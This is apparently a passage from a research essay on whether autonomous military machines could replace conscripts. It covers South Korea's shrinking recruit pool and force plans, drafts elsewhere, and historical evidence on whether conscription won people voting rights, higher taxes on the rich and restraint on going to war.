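People steered nearly all of these machines. Ground robots have some autonomy, but mostly for narrow tasks such as pointing out enemy positions to an operator, according to RAND. In November 2026, however, a Ukrainian unit scanned a route with a laser, built a 3D map from the scan and let a robot drive almost 20 kilometres by itself, according to *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026). The software did the steering, but the crew still had to watch for mines and Russian drones.

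The war is therefore a poor guide to how many people an autonomous force would need. At one run per crew per day, a thousand daily runs need 4,000 people. If each crew could supervise ten runs, 400 people would be enough, and robots would need fewer people than either trucks or carriers on foot. Better software could make this possible within a few years, without new motors or wheels.

Other findings should apply to autonomous robots too. They would still get stuck on broken ground, run over mines and need people or other machines to load and repair them. They would be just as visible to enemy drones. But they would be much less vulnerable to jamming, which currently stops many remotely operated robots, and they could keep fighting after losing contact with their crews. An army might then be able to use robots where it now has to send infantry.

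Ukraine's front has moved slowly, so units have had time to map routes, build workshops and learn which machines work. An army in a fast-moving campaign might get less from robots and drones. Controlling a hostile town is also very different from delivering supplies or storming bunkers.

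## How countries short of recruits are choosing between conscripts and machines

Ukraine turned to robots during a war because it had run short of soldiers. Governments at peace have more time to decide how to divide their money between people and machines, and their decisions roughly show how much they still value a large population. So far they disagree. South Korea plans to cut its active force by about a fifth and buy far more drones. Germany wants to increase its number of soldiers by over a third, and several smaller countries have brought back or lengthened conscription. Any comparison of these choices has to account for how many young people each country has, because a government with nobody left to draft will buy machines whatever it thinks of them.

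### South Korea runs out of young men

Nearly all able-bodied South Korean men have to serve, for 18 months if they join the army. Stratfor, a firm that analyses political risk, estimates that the country needs about 200,000 new troops a year. That fits the size of the force. About 60% of the 450,000 people on active duty are conscripts, and replacing these 270,000 every 18 months takes 180,000 recruits a year. The other 20,000 would be new officers and non-commissioned officers, such as sergeants.

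South Korea officially recorded 230,000 births in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *Almost 5% of births in Korea are outside marriage, hitting record high* (2024), though Stratfor counted 236,000. About 118,000 of the babies were boys. Even if all of them served, the armed forces would be 82,000 recruits short of today's requirement when the boys turn 20 in 2043.

South Korea's pool of recruits has already shrunk sharply, but the next large drop is roughly ten years away. The number of men aged 20 fell from 371,000 in 2015 to 224,000 in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *'Fundamental' overhaul of military service system vital for nat'l security* (2026). The defence ministry expects about the same number, 228,000, in 2035, then a fall of nearly half to 120,000 by 2043, according to 송 (2026), in *병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장*.

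A simple formula gives the force this would support:

active force = career soldiers + (people aged 20 who are liable to serve × share who become conscripts × years of service)

Yang's *Maintaining 500,000 Troops Will Be Difficult from Next Year* reports that about 80% of the men examined in 2018 were fit for active duty. With that share and 18 months' service, the formula gives 269,000 conscripts for 2025, almost exactly the current number, and 144,000 for 2043. The table adds these conscripts to either today's 180,000 career soldiers or the 220,000 that the government's plans imply.

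| Terms of service in 2043 | Conscripts | Total with 180,000 career soldiers | Total with 220,000 career soldiers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men, 10 months | 80,000 | 260,000 | 300,000 |
| Men, 12 months | 96,000 | 276,000 | 316,000 |
| Men, 18 months (as now) | 144,000 | 324,000 | 364,000 |
| Men, 24 months | 192,000 | 372,000 | 412,000 |
| Men and women, 18 months | 280,000 | 460,000 | 500,000 |

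The totals are a little high, because some of the men would become career soldiers instead of conscripts.

Korean forecasts for 2040, when slightly more men will be turning 20, are similar. Yang reports that the National Assembly Budget Office expected 350,000 to 365,000 troops under the current system. Kim and Kang (2026), in *They say the selective volunteer system is not a ‘volunteer military’*, report that experts who worked on reform plans during the 2022 presidential campaign estimated 380,000, or 330,000 if service fell to 12 months. Even these numbers may be too high. In 2023 the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses expected the force to stay above 450,000 until 2033, but it fell to that level in 2025, as Yi (2026) points out in *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military*.

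### An army cut to fit the birth rate

South Korea's defence ministry has drafted a plan to cut the active force in stages to about 350,000 by 2040 and raise the share of career soldiers from 40% to 63% (김, 2026, *이등병 사라진다”…근본부터 확 바뀌는 한국 군대*). That implies about 220,000 career soldiers and 130,000 conscripts. Because conscripts serve for 18 months, maintaining 130,000 of them would require about 87,000 recruits a year, or 72% of the men who will turn 20 in 2043. So the plan needs no more conscripts than the birth rate is likely to supply. Its target is also the bottom of the range that the Budget Office expected without any reform. The ministry seems to have based the plan on how many people it will have, not on an estimate of how many soldiers drones can replace.

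The ministry also expects machines to make up for only part of the loss. According to 송, it plans to reduce its total workforce, including civilian staff and standing reservists, from about 560,000 to 500,000. The active force would lose at least 100,000 people, but civilians and reservists would take over much of their work. Machines or greater efficiency would have to cover the remaining 60,000, about 11% of the original total.

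South Korea's most specific plan to replace soldiers with machines is for its border with North Korea. In 2026 Ahn Gyu-back, who left office as defence minister later that year, wanted to cut the number of guards there from about 22,000 to 6,000 by around 2040, if trials at each stage go well. AI would watch for intruders, which is repetitive work that suits machines, and mobile troops would still do the dangerous work of responding. *South Korea's birth rate battles erode its military might*, in the South China Morning Post, reports that the army already has a severe shortage of troops to patrol the border zone, so some of the 16,000 posts to be cut may be ones it couldn't fill anyway.

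The drone programme is still small for a country that intends to replace soldiers. The ministry wants about 30 times as many drones by 2040 but has not published how many it has now. It is aiming first for 20,000 cheap expendable drones by 2030. Ukraine was making that many small attack drones about every two days in 2025, according to figures from Azhnyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker.

South Korea will also train every member of its armed forces to fly a drone, "just as they use personal firearms", according to Bahk (2026) in *Korea launches joint drone headquarters*. The ministry planned to buy about 11,000 training drones in 2026 and to have 60,000 by 2029, roughly one per squad. These drones make a squad stronger but don't reduce the number of soldiers it needs.

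### Where the South Korean plan could fail

The plan is late as well as incomplete. In April 2026 Ahn expected the president to approve it by the end of the year (The Korea Times, 2026, *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage*). In October a reform committee and the president still had to approve it. By December a new minister, Kang Shin-chul, had announced new appointments to six of the eight four-star posts (Hwang, 2026, *Six new four-star generals*).

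President Lee Jae Myung has publicly gone further than the ministry. He wants young men to choose between short conscript service and a longer, better-paid term as a technical NCO, and he repeated the plan in his Armed Forces Day speech, according to NewsTomato's *이 대통령 "선택적 모병제 통해 간부 중심 전환"(전문)* (2026). His original version would have cut conscript service to 10 months, but the ministry wants to keep it at 18, partly because a shorter term would make the NCO route even less attractive.

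South Korea is already struggling to recruit and keep the career soldiers this plan needs. The army filled 95% of its NCO vacancies in 2020 but only 42% in 2024, according to Kim and Kang. In 2025, 4,917 army NCOs left and 1,470 joined. The plan requires about 40,000 more career soldiers in all, and the government's main response so far is better pay, including a rise in a new sergeant's monthly salary from about 2.8 million won to 3 million (roughly $2,000). If the career force shrinks instead, the total for 2043 could fall well below 324,000, and the army would lack the technicians it needs for the machines that replace conscripts.

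Stratfor doubted that technology could make up for the lost troops within a decade, and expected South Korea to rely more on its allies. Military experts in *Can Korea tackle shrinking military manpower?* (Lee, 2023) suggested longer service and a debate about drafting women. Officials were considering conscripting orphans and North Korean defectors, but this would add fewer than a thousand people a year. Six more months of service would add about 48,000 soldiers in 2043, and drafting women could keep the force at its present size without more drones.

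The government's draft includes neither longer service nor conscription of women, although North Korea has about 1.14 million troops. This is some evidence that the government thinks it can manage with fewer soldiers, but it may just show that both measures would be very unpopular.

### Germany wants soldiers it can call back

Germany has plenty of young people but has struggled to recruit them. It suspended conscription in 2011 and aimed for 203,000 active troops by 2025, but had only 184,000 in May 2022, according to Kim and Kang. A law that took effect on 1 January 2026 sets a larger goal of more than 260,000 active soldiers and 200,000 reservists by 2035, according to the Bundesregierung's *New attractive military service plan passed*. Germany had just over 190,000 soldiers in early October 2026, so it needs a net gain of about 7,600 a year to reach the active-duty goal.

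Service is voluntary and lasts at least six months. The armed forces began by sending a questionnaire to 700,000 men and women, starting with those born in 2008, according to the Bundeswehr's *Tagesbefehl zum Inkrafttreten des Gesetzes für den Neuen Wehrdienst* (2026). Men must answer it, but women don't have to. From July 2027, men born in 2008 or later must also attend a medical examination, and the armed forces summoned the first few hundred in 2026, according to ntv's *Bundeswehr beginnt mit Pflicht-Musterungen* (2026).

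If too few people volunteer, the Bundestag can order conscription, but Germany's *Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Wehrdienstes* requires it to pass another law first. The Social Democrats' parliamentary group says the state would then call up only enough men to fill the gap. A gap of 10,000 would mean calling up about 3% of the men born in one year.

The German government says the main purpose is to build up the reserves, which explains why it would accept people for only six months. They leave soon after they become useful to an active unit, but each adds a trained person to the reserve. Registration also has some value, because a large population is little use in an emergency if the army doesn't know whom to call. In 2011, Germany practically stopped recording who was liable for service, according to the defence ministry's *Neuer Wehrdienst erfolgreich gestartet* (2026).

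The voluntary system is doing well so far. The October total exceeded the law's growth targets for the first time, according to ntv's *Bundeswehr hat Anfang Oktober über 190.000 Soldatinnen und Soldaten gezählt* (2026). Defence minister Boris Pistorius said in November that Germany did not need conscription for now, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Pistorius sieht Personalplanung der Bundeswehr auf gutem Weg* (2026). The new scheme may not be responsible for all of the growth, and the Reservistenverband's *Generation Neuer Wehrdienst* raises the same doubt.

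Even after its planned expansion, Germany's military would be small for its population by South Korean standards. If both countries meet their targets, about 0.3% of Germans and 0.7% of South Koreans will be on active duty.

### Drafts return around Russia and China

Finland and Norway never gave up conscription. Six other governments have restored or lengthened it since 2015:

| Country | Change | Length | Numbers | Stated reason |
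| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lithuania | Restored in 2015 | 9 months | About 3,000 in the first year | Russia's actions in Ukraine |
| Sweden | Restored in 2017, with service from 2018 | Usually 9 to 15 months | 4,000 a year at first, with 10,000 planned by 2030 | Worsening security and too few volunteers |
| Latvia | Restored from 2024 | 11 months | Hundreds per intake at first | Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine |
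| Taiwan | Extended from 2024 | 12 months, up from 4 | About 9,000 expected in 2024, rising to over 50,000 by 2029 | The growing threat from China |
| Denmark | Extended to women in 2025 and lengthened in 2026 | 11 months, up from 4 | About 4,700 in 2024, with at least 6,500 planned by 2033 | The threat from Russia and NATO's requirements |
| Croatia | Restored in 2026 | 2 months | About 4,000 a year | Growing threats to European security |

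Lithuania and Sweden brought back conscription years before small attack drones dominated any front, so their decisions can't reflect a judgment about those drones. Fear of Russia explains the timing of the European drafts much better. The number of conscripts is also small compared with the mass armies of the twentieth century. Croatia's two months of training are enough to teach someone to handle a rifle and live in the field, but hardly enough to produce a skilled drone pilot or an infantry soldier ready for an assault.

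Taiwan is the most useful comparison with South Korea. It had fewer than 140,000 births in 2023, so its shortage will be at least as bad, yet it chose to triple the length of conscript service. Its volunteer force shrank from about 165,000 in 2021 to about 153,000 in 2024. Taiwan mainly uses volunteers in front-line combat units and conscripts to guard infrastructure and defend the rear. It is also buying tens of thousands of drones, but evidently doesn't see them as a replacement for conscripts.

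South Korea and Taiwan have chosen differently partly because they started with different terms of service. South Korean conscripts already serve 18 months, while Taiwan's four-month term had left its conscripts barely trained. A low birth rate doesn't by itself push a government towards machines, since a shortage of recruits also makes each remaining one more valuable.

### States that bet on machines

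Japan comes closer to choosing machines over conscripts. It has no conscription and has missed its recruitment targets every year since 2013, according to Stratfor. Its government has responded by using more technology, improving benefits and accepting older recruits. As an island country, Japan can defend itself largely with ships, aircraft and missiles, which need few people for their strength. South Korea can't simply copy Japan because it has a land border to defend. Taiwan is also an island, but Stratfor notes that this helps it less because China is so much larger.

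Some American officers also favor a smaller force with more technology. Cook, Hall and Spanton (2025) recommend one in *Developing Alternative Manning Strategies to Maintain the Combat Effectiveness*, partly because the United States missed its 2023 recruiting goal by 41,000 people. Only 23% of young Americans qualified for service in 2020. In their example, a supply convoy typically has 15 to 20 vehicles with two people in each, and automating the driving would free many of those 30 to 40 people. But Cook and colleagues warn that a small force is fragile because each loss matters more. They also expect people to remain part of combat for the foreseeable future.

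Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, Allen and Husain's two examples of small, rich military powers, both introduced conscription in 2014. They did so partly to strengthen national identity, which shows that a government may want conscripts for reasons unrelated to fighting. The drafts therefore don't prove that either country doubted the military value of machines.

China has far more people than its armed forces can use. Its working-age population has been falling since the early 2010s. In 2015 Xi Jinping announced a cut of 300,000 troops to modernize the forces, leaving about two million, and their size has changed little since. Outside estimates put China's yearly intake at about 400,000. Even the 9 million babies born in 2023 should include about 4.7 million boys, so the forces would need roughly one in twelve of them. South Korea would need 1.7 recruits for every boy born that year to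 keep its forces at their current size.

A shrinking workforce has therefore not forced China to reduce the size of its army. But the army now tries especially hard to recruit university students and graduates in science and engineering, mainly because its equipment has become more complicated. As the workforce shrinks, the army will have to compete harder with civilian employers for these people, so China could run short of technicians while it still has millions of potential riflemen.

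### Four explanations, and what would tell them apart

One possible reason drafts are returning while military robots spread is that machines are poor substitutes for soldiers. South Korea's plan gives this explanation some support, since machines would cover only a small part of the workforce. But the new European drafts are too small to be much evidence either way, and Germany has not drafted anyone.

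A better explanation for conscription in Europe is that governments want reserves. The German government says so, and short service makes most sense if the state plans to call people back. Reserves would also let an army train many drone operators without paying them all full-time. But these skills go out of date quickly. Ukraine redesigns its drones within weeks, so someone who learned to fly one in 2026 may need to learn again by 2030.

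Governments may also be using conscription to show resolve with little sacrifice. This could explain some of Croatia's scheme, but a two-month course for 4,000 people is unlikely to convince an enemy, because a government with no intention of fighting could easily run one. Taiwan's year of service demands more and is therefore better evidence of determination, but it also gives the army better-trained soldiers, so there is less reason to think that a draft this demanding is only a signal.

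Finally, governments may be slow to adapt. Armies take years to change their training and equipment, and South Korea is setting staffing levels for 2040 without knowing what autonomous machines will be able to do by 2030. But Ukraine has adapted faster than anyone and still wants more infantry. Slowness would be a more convincing explanation if armies experienced with drones had started turning recruits away.

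| Explanation | What it predicts for the next decade |
| --- | --- |
| Machines don't replace soldiers | Drafts grow even as drone fleets do. South Korea keeps more border guards than planned and considers longer service or drafting women. |
| Conscripts are wanted as reserves and operators | Reserves grow faster than active forces. Service stays fairly short, and governments pay for regular refresher training and drones for reservists. |
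| Drafts are cheap signals | Intakes stay small, governments spend little on equipping them, and drafts lapse when tension falls. |
| Governments are slow to adapt | Countries with the most autonomous machines cut their drafts first, even if the threat remains, and others follow. |

South Korea will be a good test, before 2036, of whether a country chooses machines when it could still keep its conscripts. Births will not force it to cut conscript numbers further until after 2035. At current terms of service, the 228,000 men who turn 20 that year could support about 274,000 conscripts, slightly more than the country has now. If South Korea still makes its scheduled cuts, and leaves suitable men at home or shortens their service, it will have chosen machines over conscripts it could have kept.

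## Whether the need for soldiers won ordinary people political rights

Replacing conscripts with machines can reduce South Koreans' bargaining power only if conscription gave them some. History suggests that conscription sometimes does give people bargaining power. Governments were much more likely to extend the vote to more people while fighting a war with conscripts. But peacetime conscription made little difference, and some dictatorships raised enormous armies without giving their soldiers any political rights.

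### Why a soldier might want a vote instead of a pension

A conscript can obey the call-up and still avoid fighting very hard. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, worked out what rulers would have to offer such people. In their model, a rich elite governs, poorer citizens fight, and the country loses any war in which too few of them make an effort. Officers catch only some of the shirkers, who then lose all future payments from the government. A citizen fights hard only if

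chance of getting caught × present value of the lost payments ≥ cost of fighting hard

Suppose a soldier values avoiding the danger and hardship of fighting hard at $50,000, and officers catch one shirker in four. To make him fight, the payments he would lose if caught must be worth at least $200,000. Ignoring discounting, a pension of $10,000 a year for 30 years is enough if he trusts the elite to keep paying it. If he expects it to stop after five years, it is worth only $50,000 to him, and his expected loss from shirking is $12,500, which is too little to make him fight.

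Citizens have good reason to doubt the elite's promise, because they can punish a broken one only by refusing to fight in the next war, and that threat is weak once a long peace looks likely. The vote solves this problem by letting citizens set taxes and payments themselves. The elite has to grant it soon after the war, when another war still seems close and breaking the promise would be dangerous, so citizens are already in power by the time the danger has passed.

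In the model, elites share power only when the threat from abroad is moderate. If defeat would do them little harm, they would rather lose than reward citizens for fighting. If defeat would ruin them, citizens can trust even a promise of money, because the elite can't risk the army refusing to fight in the next war. Under a moderate threat, elites have to offer the vote to get citizens to fight, but only if the burden of fighting is too great for a small reward to be enough.

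Robots would remove the problem of motivating soldiers, since they don't need a reason to fight. Remote warfare may already reduce it, because a drone's video feed shows officers what its pilot is doing. If officers caught three in four shirkers instead of one in four, the payments at stake would need to be worth only about $67,000.

### Conscription in peace and in war

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested the bargain on countries around the world from 1817 onwards. They studied the 1,371 country-years that had conscription data and in which some men still could not vote. Governments extended the vote to more classes of men in 47 of those country-years, starting with Portugal in 1834 and ending with Brazil in 1985. They compared years with and without conscription, and with and without a war, controlling for income, economic growth, urbanization,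 land ownership and reliance on oil and minerals.

The last column of the table assumes that the yearly chance stays the same for four years.

| Situation | Chance of extending the male vote in a year | Chance over four years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No conscription, in peace or war | 1.5% | 6% |
| Conscription in peacetime | 2.3% | 9% |
| Conscription in wartime | 11.9% | 40% |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but the jump in the third row is statistically significant. The jump also appears when Ingesson and colleagues allow for lasting differences between countries.

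The wartime result is large, but the sample with full controls includes only about 25 extensions. Governments had conscription in 87% of the years in that sample, so if wars were equally common with and without it, the sample contains only about 15 years of war without conscription. The true effect could be much smaller or larger than the estimate in the table.

Even if taken at face value, the result explains only part of the spread of the vote. Countries were at war in about 14% of the years. Together with the rates in the table, this implies that roughly a third of the extensions would not have happened that year if the country had not been fighting with conscripts. More than half of the extensions came in peacetime. Britain, for example, widened the vote in 1867 and 1884, long before it had conscription.

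Ingesson and colleagues studied 6,317 country-years that began under authoritarian rule and found no link between conscription and the broader change to democracy, which also requires free elections and a government that answers to voters or parliament. They found no link even just after wars, and no evidence that conscription prevents coups. Soldiers could apparently gain the vote and still have little control over the government.

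### Armies without rights

Ingesson and colleagues use Imperial Germany as an example of political rights granted in exchange for military service, because Otto von Bismarck gave all men over 25 the vote in the new empire in 1871, after the war with France. But most of these men had already had the vote since 1867 in the North German Confederation, and the parliament they elected could not dismiss the chancellor. Ticchi and Vindigni, by contrast, use Germany as an example of a mass army without democracy. They argue that the Prussian state got its soldiers to fight mainly by offering social and economic benefits, with only marginal political reforms.

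This fits the theory's prediction that an elite under grave threat can make believable promises of money. But France, which had just lost a war to Germany and surely faced as grave a threat, became a democracy in the 1870s. Unless someone measures the threat independently, the theory can explain either outcome after the fact.

Dictatorships are harder to reconcile with the idea that the need for soldiers won ordinary people political rights. Poutvaara and Wagener (2007) point out in *Conscription* that most countries, democratic or authoritarian, drafted their citizens in the most intense wars of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The Soviet Union mobilized more than 30 million people in the Second World War and remained a one-party state afterward.

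The incentive condition helps explain how a dictator can do this. It depends on how much a shirker loses, and he can lose his life instead of a pension. In 1942 Stalin ordered the army to set up penal units and to station detachments behind unreliable troops to stop them from retreating. Ticchi and Vindigni leave out such threats because the only penalty in their model is the loss of payments. Soviet soldiers also had a strong reason to fight that required no concessions from Stalin, since the invaders were murdering and enslaving civilians.

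Other countries widened the vote without fighting. Ticchi and Vindigni list Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands among the countries that adopted universal suffrage during or soon after the First World War, but all four stayed neutral. They mobilized troops in case of attack, so the threat of war may have mattered, but their soldiers sacrificed far less than those in the trenches.

### Claims by women and Black soldiers

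Ingesson and colleagues found no sign that conscription won votes for women alone. No country in their data conscripted women on a large scale, so such an effect would have made the result for men look like a coincidence. But women sometimes gained from laws meant for soldiers. In 1917 Canada's government needed conscripts but had little public support for drafting them, so it gave the vote to everyone serving in its forces, including nurses, Indigenous soldiers and people under 21.

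Britain's law of 1918 ended the property requirement for male voters and gave the vote to women over 30 who met one. David Lloyd George, prime minister at the time, later wrote that conscription had made people see the injustice of sending men to risk their lives for a policy they had "no share in fashioning". He applied the same reasoning to women. But the age limit excluded many of the young women who had worked in munitions factories, so the law was poorly suited to rewarding war work. French women also kept factories running during the First World War, but they did not get the vote until 1944. New Zealand's women had won the vote in 1893 without a war.

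Black Americans expected their service in the First World War to earn them equal rights. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) urged its readers to put aside their grievances until the war ended. The army drafted about 368,000 Black men, gave nearly 90% of them labouring jobs and kept them in segregated units. The government did not grant them equal rights after the war.

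*Vanguard* (Ang and Chinoy, 2025) uses the draft lottery, which called men up in random order, to measure the effects of military service. Service made Black men nearly three times as likely to join the NAACP. The effect was largest among those who had faced the worst discrimination in the army, and Ang and Chinoy found little sign that service had made the men richer or better educated. The lottery provides unusually good evidence that service caused this activism, but the study doesn't measure whether the men gained rights. Service led them to demand rights that the government had refused to grant as a reward. An automated army would produce far fewer veterans with such a grievance.

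### Conscripting wealth

Governments can also compensate soldiers for their service by taxing people who stayed at home and made money. Before 1914, no country's top rate of income tax was above 10%, according to Stanford FSI's *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*. Countries that mobilized for the First World War raised theirs above 70%, and some went above 90% during the Second.

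Scheve and Stasavage, in *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, explain high taxes on the rich as compensation. They argue that wartime governments conscripted labour but not capital, while factory owners profited from military orders. Left-wing parties could therefore present these taxes as restoring equal treatment, and right-wing parties had to make concessions to stay electable.

In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) compared inheritance taxes across countries over two centuries. They found very strong evidence that mass mobilization raised these taxes and little evidence that a wider vote did. This casts doubt on Ticchi and Vindigni's assumption that soldiers want the vote because democracies always redistribute as much as they can. If voters needed a war before they would tax large fortunes, the vote guaranteed soldiers less than Ticchi and Vindigni assume, at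 least through inheritance taxes.

Compensation also depended on how well the rich could resist. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and found that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it.

Another possible explanation is that governments taxed the rich because they needed the money. War debts sometimes exceeded 150% of a country's annual output, and comparisons between countries can't easily separate the effect of debt from that of concerns about fairness. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, avoids this problem by comparing places within Britain, which all shared the same national debt. He matched the home addresses of 839,626 British war dead to parliamentary constituencies in England and Wales. For every extra percentage point of local conscripts who died, left-wing parties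 gained about 0.47 percentage points of the vote between 1918 and 1935.

The electoral effect was modest. Tchaouchev estimates that raising the death rate by about three points would have given the left another 91 seats across seven general elections, or about 13 in each. He also found that, in 424 parliamentary votes on taxes, members from places with more deaths were more likely to support taxing the rich. The effect was strongest among Conservatives, who normally opposed such taxes. This is good evidence that these deaths changed tax policy, though debt probably mattered too.

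Wartime sacrifice doesn't always increase support for the left. Tchaouchev cites research showing that the extreme right received more support in parts of Germany with more war deaths. Soldiers and their families may demand compensation and still vote for a party that will destroy democracy.

### War and welfare

Both world wars left millions of widows, orphans and disabled veterans who needed support. Obinger, Schmitt and Seelkopf (2022), in *Mass Warfare and the Development of the Modern Welfare State*, show that Western countries introduced or reformed many unemployment schemes after the First World War and many family allowances after the Second. How severely a country had suffered mattered more than whether it had taken part. In 1950, war victims received over 30% of all social spending in some countries.

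Much of this welfare spending would have been necessary even if soldiers had no bargaining power. Governments had to deal with ruined cities, and people who had lived through bombing valued insurance more. Civilians could suffer in the same way in a war between robots, so this cause of welfare spending might outlast the need for soldiers.

The need for soldiers also gave governments a reason to invest in people before a war. Many British volunteers failed their medical examinations during the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, and the shock helped bring in meals for poor schoolchildren. A government that needs healthy recruits may pay for children's health without anyone demanding it. That reason would weaken if it needed fewer recruits, even if ordinary people kept all their political power.

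### Other reasons to widen the vote

Armed men returning from a war can frighten a government into reform, but a government may also extend rights to reward their service. Ingesson and colleagues tried to distinguish these two explanations. They reasoned that fear of revolt should produce broad democratic reforms, especially just after a war, when soldiers no longer have an enemy to fight and can turn on their rulers. They found only extensions of the male vote during wars, which favours the reward explanation.

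This test is suggestive, but a government afraid of revolt might also offer the smallest concession that could work, and offer it before the troops got home. Britain passed its 1918 law nine months before the end of the war and three months after the Bolsheviks took power in Russia, so the timing fits both the need for soldiers and the fear of revolt. Fear of revolt fits Sweden better, since it was neutral and its parliament agreed to universal suffrage in December 1918, weeks after revolution broke out in Germany.

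Industrial growth is a less likely explanation for the wartime jump, because it is gradual and Ingesson and colleagues control for income and urbanization. But it could explain why countries moved towards universal suffrage at all, with wars affecting only the timing. If fighting with conscripts merely brought the vote forward by ten or twenty years, an end to the need for soldiers would threaten political rights much less.

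The growing value of educated workers is harder to rule out as an explanation. Schools that prepared people for industrial work also helped them organize and demand the vote. Ingesson and colleagues don't control for schooling. Armies also wanted soldiers who could read orders, so industry and conscription may both have encouraged governments to educate people.

*Democracy and International Conflict* (2016) offers a military explanation for extending the vote that doesn't depend on soldiers' loyalty. Poorer citizens pay a smaller share of the taxes that fund weapons, so they are more willing to vote for a large military budget. An elite that gives them the vote therefore makes its country a more formidable opponent. This reason would apply equally if the money bought robots.

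### What outlived the draft

Britain, the United States, France and many other democracies have ended the draft since 1960, and none has taken the vote away from the groups it used to call up. Britain even lowered its voting age to 18 in 1969, nine years after it stopped conscripting. The United States did the same in 1971, while it was still drafting men for Vietnam. Campaigners there had argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote, but young Americans kept the vote when the draft ended two years later.

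Democracy can weaken while everyone keeps the vote. Hungary ended conscription in 2004 and became much less democratic after 2010. But Turkey kept conscription and also became less democratic in those years, so the draft doesn't seem to have been the deciding factor.

Taxes on the rich did not last as well. Average top rates fell sharply in the twenty countries Scheve and Stasavage studied, while total government revenue rose from 20% of national income in 1950 to 43% by the end of the century. Juliana Londoño Vélez found that war had a lasting effect on top income tax rates, according to Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015). Both findings can be right, because the rates stayed high for decades before they fell.

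The end of the draft was probably not the main reason taxes on the rich fell. Britain kept a top rate of 83% on earnings until 1979, well after its draft ended, while the United States cut its top rate from 91% to 70% in the mid-1960s, when it still had a draft. Austria and Norway still conscript, but both have abolished inheritance tax since 2008. According to EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, support for high taxes weakened as memories of the world wars faded. This explanation fits the dates better, as well as the finding that conscription won men the vote mainly in wartime.

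Welfare spending is harder to interpret. Obinger and colleagues found that countries hit harder by the Second World War spent significantly more on welfare until the late 1960s, but that the difference had almost disappeared by 1980. The gap may have closed because the other countries caught up, without anyone losing benefits.

These cases are only a partial guide to machine armies. The governments that ended their drafts still needed workers, volunteers to fight, and police officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Many also had nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies, and could bring back the draft in an emergency. Their experience therefore can't refute Garfinkel's forecast that democracy will probably recede.

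The countries that ended their drafts were also mostly rich, secure democracies, where rights were already safest. Argentina is a harder test because the army ruled it until 1983. It abolished conscription in 1994 and has remained a democracy. But no government has yet been able to do without its people as soldiers, police and workers all at once, so the effect of that on voting rights is unknown.

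## Whether conscription restrains governments from war

Even if conscription rarely won people lasting rights, it may have given them some influence over whether their government went to war. Americans are less willing to support a war if it requires a draft. But countries with conscription have started at least as many conflicts as countries without it, so replacing conscripts with machines may not remove much restraint on starting a war.

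### Why people who bear the costs might avoid war

The argument is usually traced to the philosopher Immanuel Kant's 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*. Kant argued that if a war requires the citizens' consent, they will be very cautious about starting one, because they will have to fight it, pay for it, repair the damage and live with the debt. A ruler who doesn't need their consent gives up none of his banquets or hunting, and can go to war for trivial reasons as if it were a "pleasure party".

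This argument depends on citizens' consent to war as much as on the burdens they would bear. An absolute monarch can conscript people who have no say in the war, so the argument gives no reason to expect a draft to restrain a dictator. Fighting is also only one of the four burdens, and citizens with an army of robots would still have to pay for a war and perhaps rebuild their cities.

Kant had a separate reason for wanting to abolish standing armies. An army that is always ready for war frightens other states into enlarging theirs, and the expense can make a short war look cheaper than continued peace. He made an exception for citizens who trained voluntarily from time to time to defend their country, so he was not recommending conscription. His two arguments conflict when applied to a modern mass army. Universal service exposes more families to the burdens of war, but it also gives the government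 a large force that is ready to fight.

### What a draft does to public opinion

Horowitz and Levendusky (2011), in *Drafting Support for War*, tested whether the way an army recruits affects whether Americans think a war is worth fighting. They used a survey experiment, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story and compare their answers. Conscription reduced support for war, and the result held in several settings, according to The National Interest's *News Flash* (2011).

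In *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War*, Kriner and Shen (2016) found that the effect also depends on party and fairness. In February 2011 they asked Americans about sending a large force to defend South Korea against a threatened invasion. In July 2014 they asked about overthrowing a regime that had apparently sponsored a deadly terrorist attack on an American base. They told some people that the mission would require a draft, and told some of that group whether the draft would share the sacrifice more equally.

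In the Korean scenario, a draft significantly reduced support for war only among Democrats. In the terrorism scenario, it reduced support in both parties, according to Peace Science Digest's *Military Draft, Inequality, and War Support*. In both scenarios, Democrats' support rose again if they heard that the draft would spread the burden fairly, while Republicans' views did not change significantly. A fair draft may therefore reduce support for war less than an unfair one, even though it puts more influential families at risk.

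People may oppose a draft because they fear for themselves and their families, or because they think forcing anyone to fight is wrong. *Citizens to Soldiers* (Blankshain, Cohn and Kriner, 2022) compared reactions to a volunteer force, a draft and a call-up of reserves. The draft reduced support for military action but the call-up did not, even though a call-up also takes people away from their jobs and suggests a larger war. Support was lower among people who expected more casualties, but not among those who expected a personal burden. If people object mainly to compulsion, a government can avoid that objection by relying on volunteers, whether or not it also uses robots.

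The Vietnam draft gives better evidence that personal risk matters. On 1 December 1969 the American government drew birth dates at random to set the order of call-up, and it eventually called men with numbers up to 195 out of 366. In *Caught in the Draft*, Erikson and Stoker (2011) used interviews with men who had finished high school in 1965 and found that those with low numbers became more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic than those with safe numbers. Military service did not explain the difference, so the risk of being drafted was apparently enough to change their views.

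But the sample included only 260 people, and the effect appeared only among men who had been heading for college, according to a review of lottery studies by Green and Hyman-Metzger (2024) in *Supplementary Material For “The Vietnam Draft Lottery and Whites’ Racial Attitudes”*. The review also lists less consistent results. Among 493 students in Illinois, those at risk in the 1971 lottery were more likely to want a rapid withdrawal from Vietnam. But at Northwestern University, students with unlucky numbers in 1969 were no more likely than others to sign an antiwar petition.

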